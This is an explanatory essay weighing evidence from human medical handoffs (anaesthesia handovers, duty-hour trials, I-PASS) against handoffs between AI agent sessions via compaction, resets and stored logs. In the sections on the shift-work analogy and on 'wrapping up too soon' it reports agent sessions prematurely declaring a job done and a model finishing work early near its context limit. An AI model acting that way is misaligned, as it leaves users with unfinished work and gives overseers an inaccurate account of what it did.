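# What human shift-change evidence does and does not show about handoffs between AI agent sessions

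## Two kinds of handoff, and what it takes to carry evidence from one to the other

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work from one worker to the next. Nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift, anaesthetists sometimes hand over a patient during surgery, and engineers hand over half-built software. The word now also covers cases where an AI agent stops partway through a long task and a new run of the agent continues it with little or no memory of what came before. In both settings, the one who stops is the predecessor and the one who continues is the successor.

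Medical researchers have measured human handoffs for about two decades. Experiments on agent handoffs are much more recent, so the medical results could supplement them. Whether those results apply to agents depends on how each kind of handoff works.

### How an agent works, and why it has to stop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

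On its own, a model only writes text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that runs tools for it, stores its files and manages its context. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop repeats until the task ends. The model does not change between turns. It seems to remember what happened an hour ago because the text from then is still in its context window, and it reads that text again each turn.

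The context window fills up because instructions, messages, tool results and images all count toward its limit, as does the model's earlier reasoning on recent models. Generation stops at the limit, but Anthropic warns in the same documentation that accuracy and recall fall before then, as the token count grows. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani expects that no context window on the field's current roadmap will hold a 24-hour run.

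A session is one run of an agent on one continuous context. It ends when the task ends, or when the harness clears or condenses the context. A series of sessions working on the same task one after another is a chain. Projects can use a great many sessions: Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a C compiler, capable of compiling the Linux kernel, that Claude built over roughly 2,000 of them. (That job suits many agents working in parallel, so the 2,000 did not necessarily stand in single file.)

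Two things can outlive a session: the files the agent wrote, such as code and notes, and the log of the session's messages, actions and tool results, if the harness keeps it.

### Three ways across the boundary

The most common way to continue after the context window fills is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model summarizes the older turns, and the developer can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. Harnesses often compact automatically. The default in UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is to compact once the context reaches 90% of the window. When counting losses, it is better to treat compaction as a handoff, because whatever runs afterwards starts from the summary and the few turns that were kept, even though developers tend to describe it as the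 same agent carrying on. People cannot always check what was passed on. OpenAI, for example, passes forward an encrypted item that it describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

A context reset is more drastic, because the harness clears the entire window and starts a fresh session from the files and a handoff note, a short text about the state of the work. In a design that Anthropic published in November 2025, the first session writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of required features, each marked as failing. In the example of a chat website, the list had more than 200 features. Every later session makes some progress on the list and updates the record before it stops. The successor gets a clean slate, but its work suffers if the note leaves something out. Anthropic added in March 2026 that resets also make the harness more complicated and slower, and use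 extra tokens.

The third way is to keep the log outside the window and reopen it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that writes every event to an append-only log, meaning that new entries can go in but nothing overwrites the old ones. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also ask for slices of the log, for instance the few events that led up to a particular action. (Anthropic uses the word "session" for this log. Here a session is always the run, and the log is its record.)

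Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, gives an example of the difference this makes. An agent changes a parser, a piece of code that interprets input, and runs the tests, one of which fails on empty input. After compaction, the summary reads "Parser changes attempted; tests ran." Compaction alone loses the failure. A stored log keeps it word for word, but the successor has to look for it, and nothing in the summary gives it a reason to.

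### The comparison with shift work

Anthropic's November 2025 design came with an analogy that has since spread widely, in which engineers take turns on one software project and each starts with "no memory" of what the last one did. Two kinds of failure were behind the analogy. When the company's engineers asked a model to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line prompt, it tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would find that much had already been built and prematurely declare the job done.

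Anyone who has taken over a colleague's project will recognise both, but the shift-work analogy still fits agent sessions only loosely. flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* objects that shift workers are equals who follow one another in the same role, whereas Anthropic's first session sets the terms on which all the others work. That objection is fair for the first session but much less so for the later ones, which do follow one another in the same role. A bigger difference is that the engineers in the analogy arrive with "no memory", whereas an engineer on a real night shift usually worked on the same system the night before and can telephone the day engineer at home. The analogy therefore describes a workplace unlike any hospital or factory that researchers have studied.

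A good deal hangs on how far the comparison holds. Suppose someone wants a month of continuous work from AI. They could build an agent that pursues one objective for the whole month, or they could run a chain of short sessions, each with a limited piece of the job and a note for the next. The chain gives people regular places to step in, where they can read the note, correct it, or drop the task. If chains are cheap, there is less reason to build agents that hold long-running objectives at all. If every handoff loses a lot, developers have a strong practical reason to build them anyway. (The case for chains also leans on notes that people can read, which an encrypted compaction item is not.)

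### What the operating theatre shows

Surgery provides an unusually clear human example of a complete handover, in which one anaesthetist leaves during an operation and does not return, and another finishes the case. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) pooled fourteen studies of such changes. Two of them are enough to show the difficulty, because the largest study found harm and the only randomised trial did not.

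The largest is a 2018 cohort study from Ontario. Researchers used the province's health records to follow 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. They identified 5,941 complete handovers (1.9% of operations) from a billing code that only a replacement anaesthetist submits. Within 30 days, 44% of patients in the handover group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Much of that gap comes from differences between the operations themselves. Those with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for those without, and long operations go worse for many reasons. The researchers therefore weighted the patients to make the two groups similar in age, illnesses, type and length of surgery, kind of hospital and several other factors. A difference of 6.8 percentage points remained (95% confidence interval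 4.5 to 9.1), which is about one additional bad outcome for every fifteen handovers.

In the HandiCAP trial, *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*, Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) randomised 1,817 patients in twelve German centres to a complete handover or to none. Randomising removed the problem of which operations change hands. Nearly all the patients had severe systemic disease, and their operations were major and expected to last at least two hours. In the handover group, the first handover came at a median of 144 minutes. The outcome, which combined the same three events as in Ontario over the same 30 days, occurred in 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30%) and 284 of 881 without one (33%). The difference was 2.5 points in favour of the handover, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse. Serious complications occurred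 in 22% of patients in both groups. Fewer patients died with a handover (19 against 30), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was large enough to detect the harm reported in Ontario, since its interval stops at 1.9 points of harm and Ontario's begins at 4.5. Either the weighting in Ontario failed to remove some difference between the patients, or the handovers themselves were different. The first is quite possible, because billing data contain little about how an operation was going when the first anaesthetist left. There are also signs of the second. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, which summarised a talk by the trial's lead investigator, HandiCAP included no night or weekend surgery, when tiredness probably matters more. The investigators told the doctors what information to pass on, though not how. German theatres also have a supervising anaesthetist who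 covers three or four rooms, so someone with some knowledge of the case may have stayed on while the doctor in the room changed. In Ontario, a physician typically looks after one patient directly.

The rest of the literature does not settle the question. Zou and colleagues report a pooled risk ratio of 1.44 for death or complications, meaning the risk was 44% higher with a handover. That figure is somewhat doubtful. Seven of the eight studies behind it have adjusted estimates of roughly 1.2 or lower, so the average probably rests partly on unadjusted counts. The results also vary between studies far more than chance would explain. According to the review, most of the studies record only that the personnel changed, with little or no information about what the two clinicians told each other.

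One result in the review's table suggests what a more detailed record could show. In a cohort of about 140,000 American patients, complete handovers made no clear difference, while short breaks, after which the original clinician returned, were associated with slightly fewer complications (odds ratio 0.93). The data are observational, but this fits the idea that rest helps and losing knowledge of the case does harm, since a clinician returns from a break with some rest and still knows the case.

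### Taking the bundle apart

All of these figures measure net effects. Meersch and colleagues note that a handover may reduce fatigue but may also lose critical information, and their trial randomised the two together. A difference near zero could mean that changing anaesthetists has little effect, or equally that a large harm and a large benefit cancel out. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to let its doctors go home, but it is the main question for anyone applying the result to a different kind of worker.

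The parts can be written as a sum:

**net cost of a handoff = information lost + catching-up time + responsibility gaps + inherited errors − fatigue relieved − errors caught by fresh eyes**

The baseline throughout is the same worker carrying on. Information lost is what the predecessor knew and the successor never learns. In agent chains, this includes which approaches have already failed, and Mishra-Sharma warns that later sessions will try them again if the progress file omits them. Catching-up time is the time the successor spends preparing before it can be useful. In AI Engineer's (2026) summary of the November 2025 design, each new coding session begins by establishing its working directory and reading the progress file. Responsibility gaps are tasks that each side thinks belong to the other.

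Inherited errors need more careful counting, because a worker who continues without a handoff also keeps their own mistakes. Only the extra damage done when a guess is recorded as a fact counts against the handoff. Martin reports that an agent playing Pokémon saved a wrong note about its location, then fell through the same trapdoor in all five later attempts that used the uncorrected notes.

A handoff can also have benefits. Fatigue relieved is the gain from replacing a worn-out worker, and a fresh-eyes check is the chance that a newcomer notices an error its predecessor had stopped seeing.

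The sum is only a way to keep account of the effects, which also influence one another. A longer note may reduce the information lost but take longer to read, and it may pass on the predecessor's assumptions so thoroughly that the successor no longer brings a fresh view. The parts also need a common unit, since a slow start adds risk to the patient in surgery but uses hours and tokens in software. For agents, the baseline of continuing without a handoff can also be missing. A tired anaesthetist can work another hour, though badly, whereas a model whose context window is full cannot continue until something is removed from it.

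We can predict little about agent handoffs from a net figure for human ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose two hospitals each find that a handoff adds two failures per hundred cases. In hospital A, clinicians pass on little information, but newcomers catch many errors. In hospital B, clinicians pass on more information, the staff are more tired, and newcomers catch almost no errors. Suppose also that agents differ from people in only two ways: a stored log cuts information loss to a quarter of the human level, and agents have no fatigue for a handoff to relieve.

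| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Agents, reasoning from A | Agents, reasoning from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost | +8 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Catching-up time | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Responsibility gaps | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Inherited errors | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fatigue relieved | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors caught by fresh eyes | −7 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| **Net cost** | **+2** | **+2** | **−2** | **+3** |

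If two people take the same published number and make the same two changes, the one who starts from hospital A will predict that agents gain from handing off, and the one who starts from hospital B will predict that they lose. They can't tell from the number alone which prediction to believe.

A net figure therefore transfers from people to agents only if every part of it transfers, or if the changes in the parts happen to cancel. Nobody can know whether they cancel without estimating the parts, and once those estimates exist, the human total adds little. The parts can also change between AI models, even those from the same developer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and that context resets, a kind of handoff, fixed this. Anthropic's next harness used Claude Opus 4.5, which largely didn't have this problem,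 so the company dropped the resets.

The human studies that apply best to AI agent handoffs change one factor and leave the others roughly the same. Examples include evaluations of I-PASS, a programme that standardises what clinicians tell each other at a handoff, and trials that change how long doctors work.

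## Why the work changes hands: tired people and full context windows

Most shifts end because people tire. A handoff replaces a tired worker with a fresher one, who may not know everything the first worker knew. Researchers have tested this tradeoff on trainee doctors in American hospitals, who often work 24 hours or more at a stretch. Their results conflict, largely because several things change at once when a hospital shortens a shift.

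### Trading long shifts for more handoffs

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two rotas for interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two intensive care units at one Boston hospital. On the traditional rota, three interns shared a unit and each worked every third night, in shifts of up to 34 hours. On the new rota, four interns shared a unit, worked shifts of at most about 16 hours, and overlapped for an hour in the evening to hand over properly. The researchers chose at random which rota each intern worked in which unit. Physician observers followed the interns day and night, and two other physicians, who did not know which rota was in force, judged each suspected error.

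Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional rota and 100.1 on the new one. (A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.) Mistakes in diagnosis fell most steeply, from 18.6 to 3.3. Errors fell even though the handoffs were often bad. The interns never fully adopted the template that the researchers had written for them, and the intern on night duty often did not know the history of patients who had arrived that day. In those two units, then, rest prevented more errors than the poor handoffs caused. It is harder to tell whether patients came to less harm. Preventable injuries across the units occurred at almost exactly the same rate on both rotas, but the trial was far too small to detect a moderate difference.

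Landrigan and colleagues point out that a hospital that cuts hours must either give each doctor more patients or hand patients over more often. By adding a fourth intern, the Boston hospital kept the number of patients per doctor steady, and only the number of handoffs rose.

In 2011, the body that accredits American training programmes capped shifts for first-year trainees at 16 hours, and in 2017 it again allowed 24 to 28. The iCOMPARE trial tested the cap between those changes. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, randomly assigned 63 internal-medicine programmes either to the standard rules or to flexible ones with no limit on shift length. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans, 30-day mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and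 from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones.

The researchers decided beforehand to call flexible rules no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.93 percentage points, so the flexible rules passed. The test was generous, though, because that interval is consistent with almost one additional death per hundred patients under the flexible rules. Deaths within a month also depend on many things besides how tired the trainee was.

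The most detailed trial, ROSTERS, found the opposite of the Boston trial, which surprised several investigators who had worked on both. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, studied six paediatric intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. Residents (doctors in specialist training) made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the short-shift schedule and 79.0 on the long-shift one. After adjustment for site and period, the risk of a serious error was 53% higher on the short-shift schedule.

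Tiredness can't easily explain that, because residents on the short shifts slept almost four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness. But they also handed over more patients each evening at all six units, and the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8 because this time the units did not add enough staff to make up for the shorter hours.

The investigators suspect that workload, rather than handoffs, explains the errors. They argue that handoffs increased in every unit, yet errors rose in only three, stayed about level in two and fell by roughly three quarters in one. This rules out handoffs as the cause only if an additional handoff does similar harm in every unit, and the units had different handoff procedures, although the investigators looked for a pattern in those procedures and found none. Better evidence is that the units with the heaviest workloads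 did worst under the new schedule. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Charles Czeisler, one of the investigators, describes one unit with four or five patients per resident and another that had ten before the schedule changed.

Statistical correction for workload did not settle the matter, because the result changed direction with the method. When Landrigan and colleagues entered workload in the ROSTERS analysis as a continuous number, short shifts appeared to cut errors almost by half (a relative risk of 0.54). When they sorted workload into thirds, short shifts appeared to raise errors by about a third. Neither estimate is strong evidence, so workload remains the most likely explanation, but it is not established.

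Each trial changed rest and handoffs together, and ROSTERS also changed workload. Hospitals can hardly avoid this, because they have a limited number of doctors, all of whom need sleep. A developer can start another agent session without taking a worker from other tasks, as long as somebody pays for the tokens, but the earlier session doesn't recover by stopping. If the Boston interns had never tired, the extra handoffs would still have lost case histories, and the only benefit would have been any errors a newcomer caught.

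### The last hour of a shift

The end of a shift also affects the work done before it. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) found that emergency physicians accept fewer patients as the end of a shift approaches. They also spend less time on the patients they do accept late, and those patients cost the hospital more. Chan attributes this to physicians wanting to go home. He estimates that, in the hour after they normally finish work, they are willing to spend hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to protect their free time.

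A doctor who turns away patients near the end of a shift has fewer to rush, so reducing either turning away or rushing increases the other. Chan concludes that physicians turn away roughly as many patients as they should, given that the hospital cannot stop them from caring when their shift ends.

Some of the negative effects of a handoff therefore occur before it takes place. A study that starts measuring when the successor arrives will miss the patients whom the predecessor rushed or left in the waiting room. An agent has no free time to protect, but at least one model has behaved in much the same way near the end of its context window.

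### What a long context does to the work

The model does not change between turns, so if an agent's work gets worse during a session, the cause almost has to be the text in its context window. One possibility is that there is too much of it.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a ledger of 400 records sent one per message. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy out a code, keep count of the records so far, and flag any code that had already appeared. Each step was easy on its own. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never lost count, but it got worse at recognising repeats. Its chance of making its first mistake of this kind at any given step was about 0.2% in the first half of the ledger and about 1.1% in the second.

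Some of these errors were failures to remember. In the second half, the model missed a quarter of the repeats that came 150 records after the original, against roughly one in twenty of those that came 5 or 40 records after. Oddly, it missed only a tenth of those that came 300 records after. Other errors were false alarms, in which the model mistook a new code for an old one. It did this once in the first half and 39 times in the second. The list of codes to remember grew along with the context, so length may not fully explain the errors. But the text never filled more than 60% of the window, and the model was far from its limit when the errors increased.

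The count was fragile in a different way. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its sums and copying barely changed. Long agent sessions contain similar clutter, such as old test results and files that turned out not to matter. In a follow-up that kept the irrelevant prose, Serval also reminded the model of the exact current count before each record. No runs went wrong with the reminder, while 15 of 20 did without it.

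That is encouraging for short sessions with good handoff notes, because the successor starts with a brief, accurate statement of the work and little else to distract it. But the reminder in the experiment was always right because the experimenter's software supplied it, whereas a note that an agent writes for itself may be wrong.

These results come from one small model, and larger ones do better. Within the Qwen3 family, Serval found that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models made fewer errors in recognising repeats than the 8-billion one. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from long contexts. So a handoff that clears the context window does remove a source of errors, but how much this helps depends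 heavily on the model.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The other possibility is that the model's own mistakes do the damage. It helps to begin with an agent for which this is not true. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, and the number of steps at which that chance falls to one half is

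**H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of making a mistake within 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer runs. The agent is likely to fail on long jobs even though it never tires, and a handoff would not help, because step 500 is exactly as risky as step 1.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula as a baseline and show that real models depart from it. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns, fewer than half the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, were still free of errors. Accuracy on individual turns also fell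 as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carrying forward.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with answers they had chosen, so that they could control how many were wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any remaining decline must come from length. Small models still declined, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the next answers became, even in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.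 People generally get better at a repetitive task with practice, so this is nearly the opposite of what happens early in a human shift.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely avoid the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the previous answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right more than to continue the pattern, and the software removes the working from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. In the working the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

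This immunity may not extend to real work. In the test, a model can ignore its previous total and add everything up again from the words in the conversation. An agent halfway through a program has to build on the code it has already written, including any faults. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures count agents that kept repeating a mistake. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistake removed, so some agents may have been stuck for other reasons.

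Where self-conditioning does occur, removing older turns from the model's context is a remedy. Sinha and colleagues let one non-reasoning model, Gemma3 12B, see only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it kept going. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was much less successful, partly because the checking used up the context window. Removing older turns worked so well because the task needs only the latest total from them, and few real jobs need so little.

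Starting a fresh session also works only if the error isn't passed on to it. In another of Serval's experiments, the software altered one of the model's own lines so that its count was ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a correct reminder before each later message, it returned to the right count within two steps every time. A fresh session whose note contains the wrong number would presumably continue from it, as the model did without reminders.

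### Wrapping up too soon

A third problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled, which Anthropic's engineers call context anxiety. The tendency was too strong for compaction to fix. Anthropic explains that a compacted session continues from a shortened version of the same history instead of starting fresh, so the tendency can persist. Full resets therefore became an essential part of the harness.

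When the engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the habit had largely disappeared, and the resets, in Anthropic's words, "had become dead weight". Their next harness dropped the resets, and the agents ran continuously through a whole build, with automatic compaction whenever the context grew too long. They still divided the work into sprints of one feature each.

The engineers next removed the sprints. Using Opus 4.6, they asked for a music production program that runs in a web browser, and the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The full job took about four hours and cost $124. The engineers kept one kind of changeover, in which a separate agent tested the finished program. That agent found real gaps, including a record button that captured no sound.

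Handoffs still happened, since compaction is also a handoff, but one reason for them was gone. The evidence is a developer's account of its own products, with no count of how often Sonnet finished early. Sonnet and Opus are also different lines of model, so the newer release was not the only change. Still, the engineers compared the models directly in the same harness, and as a result they removed a part they had previously thought essential.

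Sonnet 4.5 closely resembles Chan's physicians on the surface. Both take on less as the end of a shift or context window approaches, which is partly sensible because it avoids leaving a new patient or feature half done. But the causes have little in common. Physicians in any emergency department have a reason to want to go home, and a hospital can expect the same of the next physician it hires. Sonnet 4.5's habit was specific to that model, and a developer could get rid of it by switching to another.

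### How long the evidence lasts

Fatigue affects people in much the same way from one decade to the next, so a hospital can plan next year's rota around decades-old experiments. In a 1971 study, interns made almost twice as many errors in reading heart tracings after a shift of 24 hours or more as they did after a night's sleep. More than forty years later, residents in ROSTERS still performed better on alertness tests when they slept more.

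An agent's developer cannot do the same. Anthropic describes every component of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself, and recommends checking those assumptions when a new model arrives. Its engineers first tried removing many components at once and could not tell which ones had mattered, so they switched to removing one at a time. Developers also need to check for new weaknesses, because a new model could bring one as easily as it removes an old one. Sonnet's habit could also return in a successor to Opus 4.5.

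A doctor who takes a break comes back rested and still knows the patient. Leaving an agent idle overnight doesn't help, because the next morning it reads the same text, including the clutter and old mistakes. The only remedy is to remove text from its context window, which is also how it loses information. A well-chosen cut would remove the clutter and keep what matters, but as Anthropic notes, it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later turns will need.

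### A limit that does not bend

Workers can choose to stay past the end of a shift, though the quality of their work may suffer. The interns in the 2004 trial often worked longer than scheduled on both rotas, and they extended the evening overlap when patients needed it.

A context window is a hard limit, however close the model is to finishing. The harness has to act before the window is full, because the summary or handoff note takes up space in the same window. Unless the harness or the agent plans for it, the changeover can therefore come at an awkward point, such as halfway through tracing a fault. Developers can test how early to make the switch. Often, accuracy drops enough before the window fills that a fresh start would do better. When this happens varies with the model and the task.

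Claude's million-token windows are about 24 times the size of the 40,960-token window of Serval's small model. Serval's ledger used roughly 60 tokens per record, so a million-token window would hold about 16,000 records. Agents fill the window much faster when they read files and test results. If each turn added 5,000 tokens, the same window would be full after 200 turns. A larger window delays the forced handoff and allows more choice of a good moment for it, but it also lets a session continue with more old text in its context.

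## Reading the predecessor's full record

A large context window can also hold the log of an earlier session. This looks like a big advantage over people, because no doctor going off duty leaves so complete a record (though logs often lack the model's reasoning). If successors read the whole log, information lost, the first item in the sum, should shrink to very little. But reading it would add to their catching-up time, which soon becomes impractical in a long chain of sessions.

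### What doctors tell each other

In 2006, researchers recorded doctors on the medical wards of an American teaching hospital as they handed over patients to whoever covered them next. The recordings contain 503 handovers of individual patients, with a median length of 35 seconds. Only half included the patient's current condition, and in 59% the receiver asked no questions. Lack of time doesn't fully explain these gaps, since one doctor covered a patient's history, medications, current condition and tasks for the night in 42 seconds.

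The receivers who knew the patients least asked the fewest questions. Night-float interns, who look after other teams' patients overnight, asked 0.57 questions per patient, while interns taking over patients from their own team asked 1.24. The night-float interns also tended to get their information second-hand, from an on-call intern who had taken over the same patients a few hours earlier. In 22% of these second sign-outs, something important from the first was missing or wrong, and the receivers rarely noticed unless the patient came to harm.

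I-PASS is meant to change both what the departing doctor says and how the receiver responds. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers its introduction at nine hospitals, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell by 30%. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4). The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other improvements over the same period could explain the drop. But unpreventable injuries stayed about level, as expected if better handovers were responsible. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant drop in errors, even though their handovers improved too.

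*Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (ACP Hospitalist, 2022), an account of a later rollout to 32 hospitals, lists the five parts of I-PASS: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the tasks still to do, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a synthesis by the receiver. The departing doctor can write down the first four and leave, but both doctors have to be there for the fifth, in which the receiver repeats the main points back and the departing doctor corrects any mistakes. Doctors seldom do this unprompted. In the 2006 recordings, receivers read something back only 46 times in 503 handovers.

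The hospitals introduced all five parts together, along with workshops, role-play and senior doctors who observed handovers and gave feedback, so nobody can say how much of the 23% came from the read-back. An agent's handoff note can easily copy the four written parts, but if the read-back produced most of the improvement, a note with the same headings would achieve much less than I-PASS did.

### An experiment with interrupted coding agents

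In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much different kinds of record help an agent's successor. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories that uses hidden tests to check each fix. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. The researchers interrupted each run at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after the first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruptions.

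At each interruption the researchers froze the files and tested four kinds of handoff. In the first, the successor received only the files and the original task. In the other three, it also received either the predecessor's full log, a free-form summary or a structured note. The structured note had fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and a recommended next step. Software filled in some of these fields and the model wrote the rest. The researchers prompted every successor to check what it had received against the files before relying on it. Three open models served as successors (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral), for a total of 2,172 runs.

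The runs in which Qwen took over from Qwen are the closest to a chain of sessions by one agent.

| What the successor received | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary note | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured note | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens are all the tokens the model read during the run, including those it reread on later turns.

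The log saved the most events because it contains the commands, outputs and failed attempts. A successor with only the files has to work out why the code changed, and it often reruns tests that its predecessor already ran. The notes save some of that effort, but the successor still has to look up details that are in the log.

The notes nevertheless used fewer tokens, because the model rereads its whole context on every turn. With the log, the median first prompt was 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with either note. At roughly four characters per token, the difference is about 19,000 tokens. If half of the 41 events were calls to the model, the successor read those additional tokens about 20 times, which adds up to nearly 400,000, or about half of its total. (The figures for the notes leave out the cost of writing them, but the writer only has to read the log once.)

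The other two successors did not show this advantage. Gemma used slightly fewer tokens with the log than with either note, and Devstral used far fewer, 1.66 million compared with 2.30 million. Devstral needed about 50 more events with a note than with the log, and the additional turns used more tokens than the shorter prompt saved. Whether a note uses fewer tokens than a log therefore depends on how much the successor has to rediscover.

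### What the log did for the results

The effect on solved tasks was smaller and less certain. With the log, Qwen solved 95 of the 181 cases, compared with 84 from files alone. It solved 17 cases that it had failed with files alone, and failed 6 that it had solved without the log. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.035), although KC and Budathoki made several such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The 181 cases come from only 75 tasks, so they are not fully independent. Qwen's gains from the notes were small enough to be explained by chance.

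Only four of the 11 additional successes came from unfinished work, which is what handoffs are mainly for. The predecessor had left the work unfinished in 110 of the 181 cases, and the log raised the number solved there from 26 to 30, so Qwen's main gain on these tasks was in speed. Another three successes came from the 61 cases where the predecessor had already fixed the issue and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. The other four came from the 10 cases where the predecessor had broken something that used to work.

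The records helped most when the interruption came after a failed test. At those 31 interruptions, Qwen solved 48% of the cases with the log and 35% with files alone, taking a median of 122 events with files alone. The files contain the predecessor's latest attempt, but they don't show which test failed or that the latest edit was a response to it.

Every format failed in some cases. In one issue from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, only the successor with the full log succeeded. In another Sphinx issue, only the successor with the structured note did, helped by its description of the bug, the relevant test and the remaining doubts about the partial fix. In an issue from pytest, a testing tool, the successors with the log and the summary succeeded, but the structured note left it unclear whether the fix had passed its tests, and the successor with that note failed. These are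 single runs, so luck may have played a part. KC and Budathoki also found notes that gave the general story but left out an exact test command or a warning. They saw successors accept a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continue with it, and logs so cluttered that successors spent effort separating dead ends from useful evidence.

The reduction in events looks solid. When the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, the records still cut the median number of events by 43% to 59%. They also used each of the three models as the predecessor, and the log reduced events in all nine pairings.

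The experiment has no comparison group in which the predecessor carried on. It can therefore show how much better one handoff is than another, but not the net effect of a handoff, which has to be measured against the same worker continuing. Qwen's 52.5% with the log might be better or worse than the same model would have done without an interruption. The median trace of the Qwen predecessors had 107 events, compared with 99 for a successor with only the files. If those predecessor traces are complete runs, this hints that the successor did almost as much work as an agent starting from nothing.

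### When there is too much to read

The logs in *Handoff Debt* were short. A prompt of 87,000 characters is about 22,000 tokens, which fits easily into most context windows. Each successor also had only one predecessor, but chains of sessions can be much longer.

Suppose a job takes 30 sessions, each of which produces a log of 200,000 tokens, and every session begins by reading all the earlier logs. The last session has 29 predecessors, so it has 5.8 million tokens to read, or about 14,500 pages. For a chain of *n* sessions with logs of length *L*, the reading adds up to

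**total reading = L × n × (n − 1) / 2**

which here is 200,000 × 435, or 87 million tokens. The work itself came to only 6 million, so the agents would read more than 14 tokens of history for every token of work.

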